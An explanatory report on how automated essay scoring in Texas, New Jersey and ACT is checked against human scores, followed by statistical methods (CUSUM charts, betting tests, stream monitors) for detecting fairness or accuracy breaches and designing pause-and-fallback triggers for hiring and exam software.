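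The confidence cut-off is the 10th percentile, but more than 10% of answers were flagged because two versions of the engine applied it. A few days after testing closed, Cambium retrained the engine for every question, using the first human scores from the random check sample, to adjust it to what students wrote that spring. It then rescored all the answers and sent any that the new version flagged to human scorers. The agency would like to retrain the engine earlier, but it would need to get human scores back faster.

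On the grade 7 essay, 24.3% of all answers were flagged for low confidence. Two versions of the low-confidence flag that each picked the lowest tenth of the current answers could have flagged at most 20%. Cambium had calculated the percentiles on a separate set of answers, so the cut-off was fixed and the queue could grow when the engine's confidence fell. The state can therefore tell from a growing queue that confidence has fallen, which it could not do if the cut-off were reset for each batch.

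### Texas's limits and the 2024 results

The state uses different limits for short answers and essays.

| Measure | Limit for short answers | Limit for essays |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | at most 5.25 percentage points below agreement between two humans | none |
| Kappa | at most 0.10 below kappa between two humans | at least 0.70 |
| Mean difference | at most 0.15 in either direction | at most 0.15 in either direction |

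The figure of 5.25 comes from a 2015 study by PARCC, a multistate testing consortium. Essays have no human benchmark because the final score is usually the sum of two readers' marks, so there is no second human total to compare it with.

The agency concluded that every question met every limit on the full random check sample, but one short-answer English II question had breached the agreement limit on a smaller set of answers that Cambium kept out of the retraining. The engine matched the human score on 77.0% of those answers, while two human scorers agreed with each other on 84.1%, a gap of 7.1 percentage points. The gap was 4.6 points on the full sample.

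The full sample is the weaker test in one respect, because Cambium had used about 11,000 of its 45,037 answers to this question to build the new version, and engines tend to do better on answers they were trained on. The smaller set had only 1,919 answers, so chance may explain part of the breach. Even on the full sample, the question exceeded the limit for boys (5.5 points) and for students still learning English (5.8 points).

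How closely the engine matched human scorers on essays depends on the statistic. The two gave the same score for ideas on only 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade, and differed by more than one point on 7% to 13%. No limit applies to either figure. Kappa was between 0.86 and 0.92, far above the lower limit of 0.70.

The mean difference can also be within the limit when human and engine scores differ more at one end of the scale. Humans gave full marks for conventions to 16% of the third-grade essays in the random check sample, while the engine gave them to 9%. The mean difference was 0.10, within the limit, because the two agreed better on weaker essays.

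These figures probably understate how well the engine did on the scores it decided alone, because the random check sample includes low-confidence answers, which humans score anyway. The engine matched humans 72.5% of the time on average on low-confidence short answers, compared with 87.1% in the random check sample, so routing did pick out answers that the engine scored less reliably.

### What a breach leads to

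During testing, Cambium gave the agency four monitoring reports a day on the amount of routing and the engine's agreement with humans. The agency describes the limits as a way to identify poorly performing questions. In its account of spring 2024, it doesn't mention any required action after a breach or any automatic halt. Cambium retrained the engine for every question, so the retraining wasn't a response to a breach.

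In 2026 the agency was firmer, telling The Austin Chronicle that if an engine "does not sufficiently replicate human scoring", scoring pauses, the engine is reprogrammed and all affected answers are rescored. This sequence is sensible, and it does little harm to students if an exam agency acts before releasing results. But the agency's statement doesn't define "sufficiently" or explain who orders the pause. On this evidence, Texas has a way to detect scoring problems and a planned response, but no pause trigger.

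### Zeros that no human reviews

The software gives some answers a zero without human review. An essay gets this automatic zero if it has fewer than nine words or if at least 80% of its text exactly matches the reading passage, the question or the directions. Blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", text repeated over and over and answers written mainly in Spanish also get this automatic zero.

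In grade 3, 9.6% of the 357,552 essays had too few words and 5.4% were mostly copied, about 53,600 essays in total. Across all grades, the shares were 4.7% and 3.9%.

Most of these zeros are probably right. Human scorers also have codes for insufficient answers and for answers without original writing, and the state chose the rules after studying answers from 2023. The copying rule is riskier than the word-count rule. A child who copies 160 words from the passage and adds 40 of her own gets a zero, though a human might give a point for an idea in those 40 words.

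The monitor can't detect essays that were wrongly given an automatic zero. The agency leaves all automatic zeros out when it calculates agreement, kappa and mean difference, and the random check sample appears to exclude them too. In grade 3 that sample contained 8.5% of all essays, which is about a tenth of those left after the automatic zeros are removed, and the other grades fit the same pattern. The agency could check for these errors by having humans read 300 randomly chosen automatic zeros. If none deserved a point, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of automatic zeros were wrong.

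Parents could easily have misunderstood which answers went to human scorers. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) lists the codes an answer can receive, including those for too few words and copied text, and states that coded answers go to trained human scorers. But in spring 2024, only three of the nine codes sent an answer to a human scorer.

### The rescoring dispute

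A school district or parent can ask the state to have a human rescore a test. The district pays $50 if the score doesn't rise. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% came back with higher scores. Districts across the state had submitted about 21,600 tests by then, and 28% of the scores had changed, with reviews still under way.

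At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students moved from failing their English exam to passing it. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English.

Third grade stood out. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests, and scores rose on 85% of them, in nearly 40% of cases by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted.

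The state replied that the increases were a tiny part of more than 3 million reading tests and that districts usually submit tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of changing. It added that human scores had also been challenged and that any scoring of writing varies. Its rules don't allow a rescored test to lose points.

Several districts sued the Texas education commissioner in 2024, partly over computer scoring. A state appeals court ruled against them on 3 July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that the state's experts had supported the scoring's validity and reliability in detail. In his view, rescoring can show whether the scoring engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

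Brister's point is correct, but it also weakens the state's evidence. Agreement, kappa and mean difference all measure how closely the engine matches human scorers, so they can't establish which score is right either. If the state relies on human scores to approve the engine, it should also accept them as grounds for questioning it.

### What the rescored tests can show

The tests that districts submit for rescoring don't show the overall error rate, because districts may not choose them at random. Suppose a district has 50,000 tests and submits 5,000, and 1,750 of those (35%) get higher scores. The share of all its tests that were scored too low would be about 35% if staff chose the tests at random, but only 3.5% if they found and submitted every test that was scored too low.

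Because rescoring can't lower a score, some scores will also rise even when the engine is fair on average. In the random check sample from 2024, humans and the engine gave different scores for ideas to 41% of third-grade essays, though their averages were almost the same. If humans rescored a similar set of essays and the state kept only the increases, about a fifth of the essays would gain points for ideas alone. The statewide 28% and Dallas's 35% are therefore weak evidence that the engine was too strict.

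The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. When errors are balanced, rescoring can raise at most about half of a random selection, so an increase in 70% or 85% of tests requires either skilful selection or scores that were too low overall. Selection could have a large effect. In 2024, humans and the engine differed by more than a point on ideas in 7% of third-grade essays. That would be about 700 essays in a district with 10,000 third-graders, perhaps half of them scored too low. Staff who found most of those could submit a batch of 450 made up largely of likely increases. But ordinary disagreement doesn't often produce jumps of four points.

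The automatic zeros might account for some of those jumps, because an essay that the software scored 0 gains 4 points if a human gives it a 4. The published figures don't show how many of the rescored essays started with a zero. The best evidence on the third-grade essay would be the state's random check sample for spring 2025, since nobody chose those essays for looking wrong and the human scores could be lower or higher than the software's.

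### Automatic rescoring and the 2026 tests

Texas has since changed the procedure so that, starting with the December 2025 tests, a human automatically rescores the essay when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rescoring of certain reading tests only from the 2027–28 school year, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

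This rule selects essays by whether one more point would change the student's result, while the confidence rule selects them by how likely the engine is to be wrong. An essay can therefore reach a human even if the engine scored it with high confidence. Students who landed just above a level don't get a second reading, so the policy can correct errors that hurt students but not those that helped them.

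Automatic rescoring adds considerable work. In Northside, a San Antonio district, it affected 23% of the reading tests in grades 3 to 8, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). The neighbouring Somerset district found that the state had already rescored most of the answers its schools had flagged.

Requests rose anyway, from 21,620 in spring 2025 to 64,489 in spring 2026, KSAT reported. About 13,300 of the 2026 requests, or 21%, led to a higher score. A lower success rate is to be expected when districts submit many more tests and the state has already rescored the near misses. At $50 for each unsuccessful request, districts would owe about $2.6 million. Families and districts that can't risk the fee are less likely to have an error corrected.

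Humans had given the original score in 42% of the 2026 increases, though they score only about a quarter of all answers. A human score was therefore about twice as likely to be raised as an engine score. Humans receive the unusual and borderline answers, so this doesn't mean that they score worse than the engine. But with human scores raised this often, returning to human scoring would not end the dispute.

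Success rates also varied with the type of test a district submitted. Scores changed on 29% of the tests Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City submitted from grades 3 to 8, but on only 8% of its high-school English tests. Northside submitted 60 tests from one school, and three of them reached a higher performance level.

Two other reports from 2026 do not show errors by the engine. Texas Public Radio (2026) covered a correction that raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts, but the correction concerned typed answers of a word, number or phrase, which the engine does not score. ATPE's *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from a Texas teachers' association, reports that no third-grader received full credit for the 2026 essay. If humans scored about a quarter of those essays, as they do overall, they gave no full marks either, so the question or the scoring standard is a more likely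 cause than the engine alone.

### New Jersey's 2026 tests

New Jersey adopted a similar system, also using Cambium's engine, for its new tests in spring 2026. According to Government Technology, Cambium was to train the engine on human scores from practice tests that students took the previous October and November. Students may write less, or less carefully, on a practice test than on the real one, so agreement with human scorers measured in the autumn might not hold in the spring. Texas deals with this by retraining on answers from the live test.

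A state spokesperson said that humans would review "unusual" or "borderline" answers and that regular checks would ensure the engine's scores matched human scores. He gave no numerical limit on scoring error and did not say what would happen if the engine failed a check, so outsiders can't tell whether any level of error would trigger a response.

New Jersey once had a stronger safeguard. From around 2016, a human and an engine both scored every piece of writing, and a second human read it if the two scores were far apart. This catches errors in scores the engine gives with high confidence, which are missed when humans read only the essays it scores with low confidence, but a human has to read every essay. The state gradually abandoned the arrangement and let the engine score most essays alone. The president of the state's largest teachers' union wants a human to check the writing of every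 student who fails. His proposal resembles the Texas rule but would also cover students who fail by a wide margin. The demand is understandable after errors in AI grading led to about 1,400 wrong scores in Massachusetts.

### ACT's engine

ACT, which runs a US college admissions test, uses a scoring engine for one of the two scores that each essay receives. In *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report*, Wood, Nam and Li (2026) tested a new version on 5,128 essays about 11 topics that were not part of its training. ACT requires a kappa of at least 0.70 and a mean difference of no more than 0.15. On its scale of 1 to 6, scores must also match exactly on at least 60% of essays and be within one point of each other on at least 95%.

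The engine passed easily when all topics were combined. It matched the first human on 70% to 72% of essays across the four aspects of writing it scored, while two humans matched each other on about 68%. Kappa was between 0.82 and 0.85.

The results for single topics were worse. Of the 44 mean differences, one for each aspect of each topic, 10 were outside the limit, and these were in 3 of the 11 topics. Two other topics supplied 60% of the essays, so the overall figures mostly reflect those two. The earlier version had done worse, with 13 outside the limit across 5 topics.

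Chance may explain some of these breaches. The topic with the largest differences, 0.22 to 0.27, had 185 essays. The typical chance error for that number is about 0.05, so it is very unlikely that this engine was as strict as humans on that topic. Another topic had only 105 essays and differences of up to 0.19, which an engine within the limit could easily produce by chance.

Wood and colleagues judged the engine suitable for use. They write that if it misses the limits on a topic during live testing, ACT "can" have at least two humans score that topic. This fallback is well targeted because it replaces the engine only where it fails, but the wording does not commit ACT to using it. A clear breach may also take a long time to emerge on a topic with few essays.

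ACT's results also show why one kappa limit doesn't suit every scale. On the 1-to-6 scale, the engine's scores for ideas and analysis had an exact agreement of 71% and a kappa of 0.85. When Wood and colleagues used a 2-to-12 scale and compared the engine's scores with the final human scores, exact agreement fell to 57% and kappa rose to 0.91. A longer scale usually lowers exact agreement and raises kappa, and the final human score is less noisy because it normally combines two readers' scores. A kappa of 0.70 is therefore a lenient limit for Texas's essay scores, which also combine two readings on a longer scale.

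ACT applies a stricter mean-difference limit of 0.10 for differences between groups of students. Two results on the 1-to-6 scale exceeded it, both for development and style. The difference was 0.20 for Hispanic students, whom the engine scored higher than the human did, and 0.14 for students of more than one race. Before the engine converted its decimal predictions into whole scores, the difference for Hispanic students was only 0.05. The breach therefore probably came from the cut-offs that turn a prediction such as 3.4 into a 3 or a 4, which ACT could adjust without retraining the model.

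## Detecting a breach while decisions keep arriving

ACT tested its engine once, on a fixed set of essays. A monitor on a live system repeats its test as new decisions come in, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

### False alarms from repeated checks

Suppose an employer compares men's and women's selection rates every month, using only that month's applicants, and treats a gap as a breach if it is significant at the 5% level. If the software treats both sexes alike, each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests, it is 93%.

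Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each month's separately, lowers the chance of a false alarm, but ten evenly spaced tests still give a chance of about 19%, and it keeps rising with more tests. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish a monitor with a small chance of error at each moment, which will almost surely be wrong at some point if it runs forever, from one whose small chance of error covers all moments together. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built both kinds for simulated bank lending and college admissions. The second kind reports a wider range for the true gap because it has to limit the chance of error over the whole run.

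An employer that knows it will test twelve times can use the Bonferroni correction, which raises the z needed for an alarm from 1.96 to about 2.9. If it doesn't know how many tests it will run, it could allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm on the first test and halve that chance for each later test, which keeps the total below 5%. But the twelfth test would be allowed only about a 0.001% chance, so the monitor would become nearly useless within a year.

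### The CUSUM chart

Separate monthly or weekly tests also ignore the weeks before. Several slightly bad weeks in a row may be strong evidence of a fault even if none is alarming alone. The CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", adds them up. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and factories have long used it to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. After each new measurement x, the monitor updates a running total S:

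S = max(0, S + x − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

Measurements above the reference value k increase the total S, and h is the limit on S. Good weeks reduce S, but never below zero, so a long good record can't offset a new fault.

Suppose recruiters at Ruth's employer recheck 100 randomly chosen rejections each week. Over six weeks they overturn 4, 5, 4, 7, 8 and 8% of them. The employer has set k at 5 and h at 6.

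| Week | Overturned | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0 + 4 − 5 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 0 + 5 − 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4% | 0 + 4 − 5 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7% | 0 + 7 − 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 8% | 2 + 8 − 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8% | 5 + 8 − 5 | 8, alarm |

The alarm comes in week six. A fixed limit of 10% in any one week would not have raised one, although the share of overturned rejections had doubled.

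A common choice for k is halfway between the normal rate and the rate the organisation wants to catch, here 4% and 6%. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real breaches. According to *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), this delay grows at most in proportion to h.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applies CUSUM to differences between groups in 21 combinations of model and dataset, including law-school and student records. The models were first given a correction meant to bring the gap between groups below 0.1, and the gap then widened again in a simulation. CUSUM flagged nine combinations within two steps, because the correction had never worked. For five others, the alarm came seven or eight steps after the gap began to widen, and for the remaining seven it never came. CUSUM is good at finding small, lasting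 faults but can miss larger, brief ones. In one of the seven missed cases, a model for student data, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 but didn't stay high long enough for the total to reach the alarm limit.

The researchers chose the size of each simulated change, so their counts measure how the chart behaves, not how often real models get worse. Medical studies have the same limitation. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports few false alarms and short delays, but its results come partly from simulated changes. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies CUSUM to differences between patient groups, calls its work an "initial probe".

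### Counting the delay in people

An employer can choose h by estimating how many people a fault would harm before the alarm goes off. Suppose the software rejects 1,000 applicants a week, and recruiters normally overturn 4% of the 100 rejections they recheck. If a fault raises the true rate to 8%, the software wrongly rejects about 40 more people a week than usual, or 20 more if the rate rises only to 6%.

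| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm | Extra wrong rejections before the alarm, at 8% | Extra wrong rejections before the alarm, at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 6 months | 80 (2 weeks) | 80 (4 weeks) |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | 2.4 years | 120 (3 weeks) | 140 (7 weeks) |
| CUSUM, h = 9 | almost 10 years | 160 (4 weeks) | 200 (10 weeks) |
| 10% or more in one week | 2.8 years | 140 (4 weeks) | 260 (13 weeks) |

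The smaller fault harms at least as many people as the larger one because it goes unnoticed for longer. An employer that worries only about large faults will therefore underestimate the harm.

The fixed 10% limit and the CUSUM chart with h at 6 give false alarms about equally often, so their delays can be compared fairly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on language models that make things up, likewise sets every detector to the same average interval between false alarms before comparing delays. Otherwise the most sensitive detector would always look fastest. The fixed limit and the CUSUM chart differ little when the rate doubles, but the CUSUM chart cuts the harm from the smaller fault almost in half.

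Whether to set h at 3, 6 or 9 depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. Suppose a fault that doubles the rate occurs once every two years. Raising h from 3 to 6 avoids about 1.5 false alarms a year and adds about 20 wrong rejections a year, or 13 for each false alarm avoided. Raising it from 6 to 9 adds another 20 a year but avoids only one false alarm every three years, or about 60 wrong rejections for each. If an alarm takes an analyst an afternoon, avoiding a false one isn't worth 13 wrong rejections, and h should be 3. If an alarm stops hiring for a week, 6 may be reasonable, but 9 is hard to defend.

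### Tests that remain valid however often one looks

A CUSUM chart that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, however high h is. A betting test instead limits the chance of ever raising one. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) adapted such tests to check whether a deployed model treats two groups alike.

Imagine a sceptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the software favours men. It processes one man and one woman at a time, and she stakes 30% of her wealth on each pair. If the man advances and the woman doesn't, her wealth grows by 30%. If only the woman advances, she loses 30%, and if both get the same result, nothing changes. In symbols,

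new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (m − w)),

where λ is the stake of 0.3, and m and w are 1 if the man or woman advances and 0 if not.

If men and women have the same chance of advancing, her gains and losses cancel on average, however she chooses the stakes. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%. To see why, suppose she stops playing as soon as she has 20. Her average final wealth is at least 20 times the probability of getting there, and it can't exceed the 1 she started with. The bound covers the whole run, so the employer can check her wealth after each applicant and stop whenever it likes.

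At Ruth's employer, 55% of men and 40% of women advance. The sceptic would win 33% of the pairs and lose 18%. Her wealth would typically grow by about 2.3% per pair and reach 20 after roughly 140 pairs, fewer than half of the 300 the employer has processed.

The best stake depends on the size of the gap, which isn't known in advance. Chugg and colleagues therefore start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, using only earlier results. Their bound on the average time to detection grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the bound about four times as long.

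The test can also allow for a tolerated difference, which the monitor subtracts from each result before settling the bet. If the true gap is 15 percentage points and the employer tolerates 10, only 5 points count as evidence, and detection takes about nine times as long. Since the software might favour either group, the sceptic splits her money between two games, so one of them must multiply its starting wealth by 40 instead of 20.

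An employer with a limit on the impact ratio could bet on 0.8 × m − w, which averages zero or less when women's selection rate is at least four-fifths of men's. If 55% of men and 40% of women advance, the average is only 0.04, and the sceptic would need about 1,500 pairs to show a breach. So 140 pairs are enough to show that women advance less often than men, but not that the ratio is below 0.8.

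Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a conventional test repeated on successive batches of data. They used real credit-default, US census and health-insurance records, and models that could be made unfair, but did not test a system in use. Without any correction, the conventional test was occasionally faster than betting, but only when its false-alarm rate was above about 50%. With the halving correction, it was slower. Betting kept to the chosen false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest method at any given rate.

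A betting test can take longer to detect a fault if the system was sound at first. With a constant stake of 30% and both sexes advancing half the time, the sceptic's wealth would typically fall to about 0.09 after 100 pairs. If the software then began to treat women as Ruth's employer does, the sceptic would need about 245 more pairs to reach 20, instead of 140. A CUSUM chart avoids this because S can't fall below zero. The adjustable stake also helps, since it stays small while there is no gap to find. Chugg and colleagues prove that the wait after a fault begins follows the same formula, up to a constant factor.

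### Many groups and fixed deadlines

An employer that monitors ten groups could run ten betting tests and raise an alarm when any wealth reaches 200. The higher limit keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) examine combining the evidence by averaging or multiplying the wealths, with an alarm at 20 in either case.

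| Wealth in ten tests | Highest, limit 200 | Average, limit 20 | Product, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in each of the ten | 2 | 2 | 1,024, alarm |
| 500 in one, 0.5 in the others | 500, alarm | 50, alarm | 1 |

Multiplying works best when many groups have a small problem, and averaging works best when one group has a large one. Since nobody knows beforehand which case will occur, Bharti and colleagues recommend putting half the money on each method. In their simulations with 250 groups, this detected the problem nearly as fast as the better method every time. They also tried it on a model that classifies medical images from ten combinations of body part and scan type.

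Multiplying the wealths is safe only if the tests are independent. They are not independent when an employer compares Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants with the same White applicants, because an unusually successful week for White applicants would raise all three wealths together. The employer can still use the average. An alarm from either the product or the average doesn't identify the group it concerns, so the employer has to check the separate wealths.

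An exam agency has to release results on a fixed date, so evidence that arrives later is of little use to it. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) adapts the betting strategy to a hard deadline, and *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) designs bets around a reward that depends on when the alarm comes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose the next cases based on what they have already found while keeping the 5% guarantee.

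Outside auditors often can't monitor an employer's decisions as they are made. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) covers an auditor who sends cases from a fixed collection to the deployed model until there is enough evidence for a verdict. This method can reveal a fault in the model, but not a change in who is applying, because the collection stays the same.

### Monitors written as rules

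Somebody also has to turn the limit into software that reads the decisions as they arrive. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) use RTLola, a language for writing monitors that engineers have also used for unmanned aircraft and computer networks. An RTLola specification lists the incoming data (such as each applicant's sex and result), the quantities to calculate from them, and one or more "triggers", which raise an alarm but do not stop anything.

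The first few decisions are a problem for any such monitor. If the first man advances and the first woman doesn't, the gap is 100 percentage points. Baumeister and colleagues therefore give the monitor a prior, which is an assumed selection rate, and a confidence, which is the number of imaginary applicants that the assumption counts for:

estimated rate = (number advanced + prior × confidence) / (number of applicants + confidence).

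With a prior of 0.5 and a confidence of 24, the estimates after that first pair are 13/25 for men and 12/25 for women, a gap of only 4 percentage points.

They tried these settings in a simulated company with a limit of 10 points. In the fair version, men and women each had a 50% chance of acceptance, and the monitor raised no alarms. In the unfair version, women had only a 20% chance, and the monitor raised alarms constantly from about time point 85.

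The prior delays true alarms as well as false ones. If results matched the true rates exactly, the estimated gap in the unfair company would pass the 10-point limit after 12 applicants of each sex at a confidence of 24, and after 50 at a confidence of 100. If women's true chance were 38%, making the true gap 12 points instead of 30, it would take 120 applicants of each sex at a confidence of 24. A simulation with a 30-point gap is therefore an easy test of a 10-point limit.

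The prior also lacks a guarantee like Ville's inequality, so an employer has to run simulations to find out how often its settings cause false alarms. Baumeister and colleagues did this for university seminar places, with 2,000 invented scenarios of 100 applicants for each of four allocation methods. At a limit of 0.1 and a confidence of 80, allocating places at random caused 187 times as many alarms as a method that equalised acceptance rates between the sexes. At a confidence of 30, it caused only about 6 times as many. They recommend choosing settings that produce the desired contrast between methods. But the gaps in random allocation arise by chance, not bias, so an employer looking for bias would count those alarms as false. The employer would do better to simulate a sound system and one with the smallest fault it wants to catch.

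Writing such specifications used to be laborious. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, add commands for probabilities to RTLola and a screen that plots the results as they come in. A limit on the difference between two groups' selection rates now takes one line:

`trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε`

Here *a* means that the system accepted the applicant, *g* that the applicant belongs to a particular group, and *¬g* that the applicant doesn't. The line means "raise an alarm if the group's acceptance rate differs from everyone else's by more than the limit ε". The user can add a prior or restrict the calculation to a recent period.

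The developers ran FairMon on real content-moderation decisions from the Google Play Store for December 2025. Software alone handled over 90% of the reported content in Italian and English all month, but the share for German often fell below 80% on weekdays and came close to 100% at weekends. A single monthly figure would have hidden that pattern. These tools have not yet been tested on real hiring or exam-scoring decisions. The hiring results come from simulation, and the other real data are historical records from COMPAS, a criminal-justice tool, which the researchers replayed.

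### Missing outcomes

Faster statistical methods don't help when the necessary data don't exist. An employer can estimate what share of its hires were mistakes, but not what share of its rejections were, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. If the software starts to reject many suitable women, the performance records of the women who are hired may look as good as before.

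Lending has the same gap, since a bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for this setting that tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores. The monitor needs a known rule to infer how each repayment or default changes the average. Hiring has no equivalent score that everybody has and that each decision changes by a known amount.

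An employer can fill part of the gap by interviewing some rejected applicants at random. Suppose it rejects 5,000 people and interviews 100 of them, and the interviewers judge 12 of them suitable. The best estimate is that 600 of the 5,000 were suitable, with a plausible range of about 350 to 1,000. The range is wide, but without the interviews the employer would have no estimate. Interviews also don't measure job performance directly, so the employer would have to hire some of these people to check the interviewers' judgement.

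To combine the 100 interviews with data on the applicants it advanced, the employer must count each interviewed person as 50 rejected applicants. The betting tests of Chugg and colleagues keep their false-alarm guarantee with weighted data, but they take longer to detect a breach when the weights are large. In their experiment with insurance records, the test needed more data when they sampled people from different regions at unequal rates than when they sampled evenly.

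Dropout predictions have a different problem, because acting on a prediction changes the outcome. If a school tutors a pupil who would otherwise have left, and she graduates, the prediction counts as wrong. More effective tutoring therefore makes the system appear less accurate. A school with more flagged pupils than tutoring places could allocate the places by lottery and measure the predictions' accuracy on the pupils who missed out.

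An outside monitor may have incomplete data even on the decisions themselves. For instance, a regulator might learn each applicant's group and result but not their qualifications. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) shows that a monitor can still estimate group differences from such records, provided the system behaves the same way throughout. Because the method assumes no drift, a regulator could use it to measure a persistent difference but not to detect a new one.

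### Late outcomes

A monitor may have to wait a long time for the outcomes it needs. Courts use COMPAS, for example, to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. When Baumeister and colleagues replayed records of screenings in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, their monitor could not determine whether the fairness limit had been breached for the first two years, because nobody could confirm sooner that a defendant had not reoffended within that period. Once outcomes were available, the monitor took less than a month to establish that the rates of wrong high-risk labels for Black and White defendants differed by more than the limit of 0.1.

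Baumeister and colleagues consider the two years a small drawback because courts use such tools for a long time, but it looks larger if we count the people screened in the meantime. An employer that judges its new staff after a year and screens 1,000 applicants a week will have screened 52,000 before it has the first final judgement. After a delay that long, it hardly matters whether the test needs two weeks or four.

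Using outcomes as soon as they are known can be misleading, because failures often appear before successes. Suppose 10 of 100 new employees leave within three months, and the employer judges the other 90 after a year. At three months, the employer has only 10 outcomes, all failures. The COMPAS monitor avoids this error by counting each defendant's outcome only after the full two years, even if the defendant reoffends in the first week.

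In the meantime, an employer can monitor measures that are available immediately, such as selection rates and the share of rechecked rejections that recruiters overturn. Both can miss problems, since selection rates don't measure suitability and recruiters may share the model's bias. When the job-performance data arrive, the employer should use them to check whether the earlier measures were misleading.

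By the time data on job performance arrive, the vendor may have replaced the model. If it releases a new version every six months and the data take a year, they always describe a version no longer in use. The employer can ask the vendor to score earlier applicants with the new version and compare those scores with their job performance, but this comparison is possible only for applicants the old version let through.

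## Pausing, falling back and restarting

Detecting a breach two weeks sooner helps applicants only if the employer acts on it. The right response depends on how strong the evidence is, how widespread the fault is and how good the fallback is.

### From a notice to a full stop

An employer or exam agency has five main responses, listed here from the mildest intervention in the software to the most severe.

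| Response | What changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | A named person gets the alarm, and decisions continue | The evidence is weak, or nobody has acted on the results yet |
| Route every case to humans | The model keeps scoring, but humans decide | A fault is likely, its cause is unknown and there are enough reviewers |
| Return to an earlier model | The previous version decides | The fault began with an update, and the people assessed have not changed |
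| Stop one job or exam question | The fallback takes over there, and the software continues elsewhere | The breach is confined to that job or question |
| Stop the whole system | The fallback takes over everywhere | The cause affects every decision, or the monitor has stopped working |

A fallback that changes the model less can take more work. Routing every case to humans leaves the model unchanged but takes a great deal of labour, while returning to an earlier version may take an engineer an hour.

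A notice is enough when the alarm could easily be false. The testing agency's alarm at 21 mismatches in 200 essays goes off on 88% of bad days and 12% of good ones. If one day in ten is bad, in 1,000 days it goes off on 88 bad days and 108 good ones, so more than half of the alarms are false. The director should have more essays read before she stops anything. With an alarm at 81 mismatches in 800 essays, about 85% of alarms would be real.

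When humans take over scoring every essay, the agency should keep the engine scoring too, without showing them its scores. Each essay then has two independent scores, which help the agency find the fault and later test the repair.

An earlier model is a good replacement if an update caused the problem, as at the employer whose software began to advance fewer women after a change in October. It does not help against drift. When New Hampshire introduced new writing prompts, for example, an older version of the scoring engine would not have been trained on them either. Before switching back, the employer should run the old version, with its old cut-off, on last week's applicants and check that the results fall within the employer's limits.

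Stopping only the affected job or question avoids disrupting the ones that work. At pymetrics, 82 of 772 positions were in breach for Black applicants after correction for multiple tests, and a full stop would have interrupted the other 690. A full stop is better when the jobs share a fault, such as a data error that has attached scores to the wrong applicants.

### What a pause trigger has to specify

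Ruth's employer began with a single rule, that the impact ratio must not fall below 0.8. With only that rule, managers have to argue about everything else on the day of the breach, when some of them have vacancies to fill. A complete trigger has eight parts.

| Part | What Ruth's employer could write |
|---|---|
| Measure | Women's and men's selection rates at the software's stage, checked monthly on all applicants so far this year |
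| Limit | Pause if the impact ratio is below 0.80 and z is at least 2.9 |
| Minimum data | 100 applicants of each sex; until then the job counts as untested |
| Scope | All shift-supervisor openings that use the same model and cut-off |
| Override | The head of personnel only, in writing, for at most seven days |
| Fallback | Recruiters read every new application against written criteria, without the score |
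| Restart test | An impact ratio of at least 0.90 on the repaired model's scores for 300 women and 300 men, and a recheck of 100 random rejections |
| People already decided on | Recruiters reread every rejection since the last check within the limit; nobody who advanced loses their place |

The z threshold of 2.9 accounts for twelve checks a year. The employer has 300 applicants of each sex, a ratio of 0.73 and a z of 3.7. These figures meet both conditions, so the software stops.

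There is a mathematical reason for the minimum as well as a statistical one. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) give the example of a target acceptance rate between 60% and 70%. After four candidates, the rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so even a sound system is outside the target. They use the term "burn-in" for the initial period in which the target does not apply.

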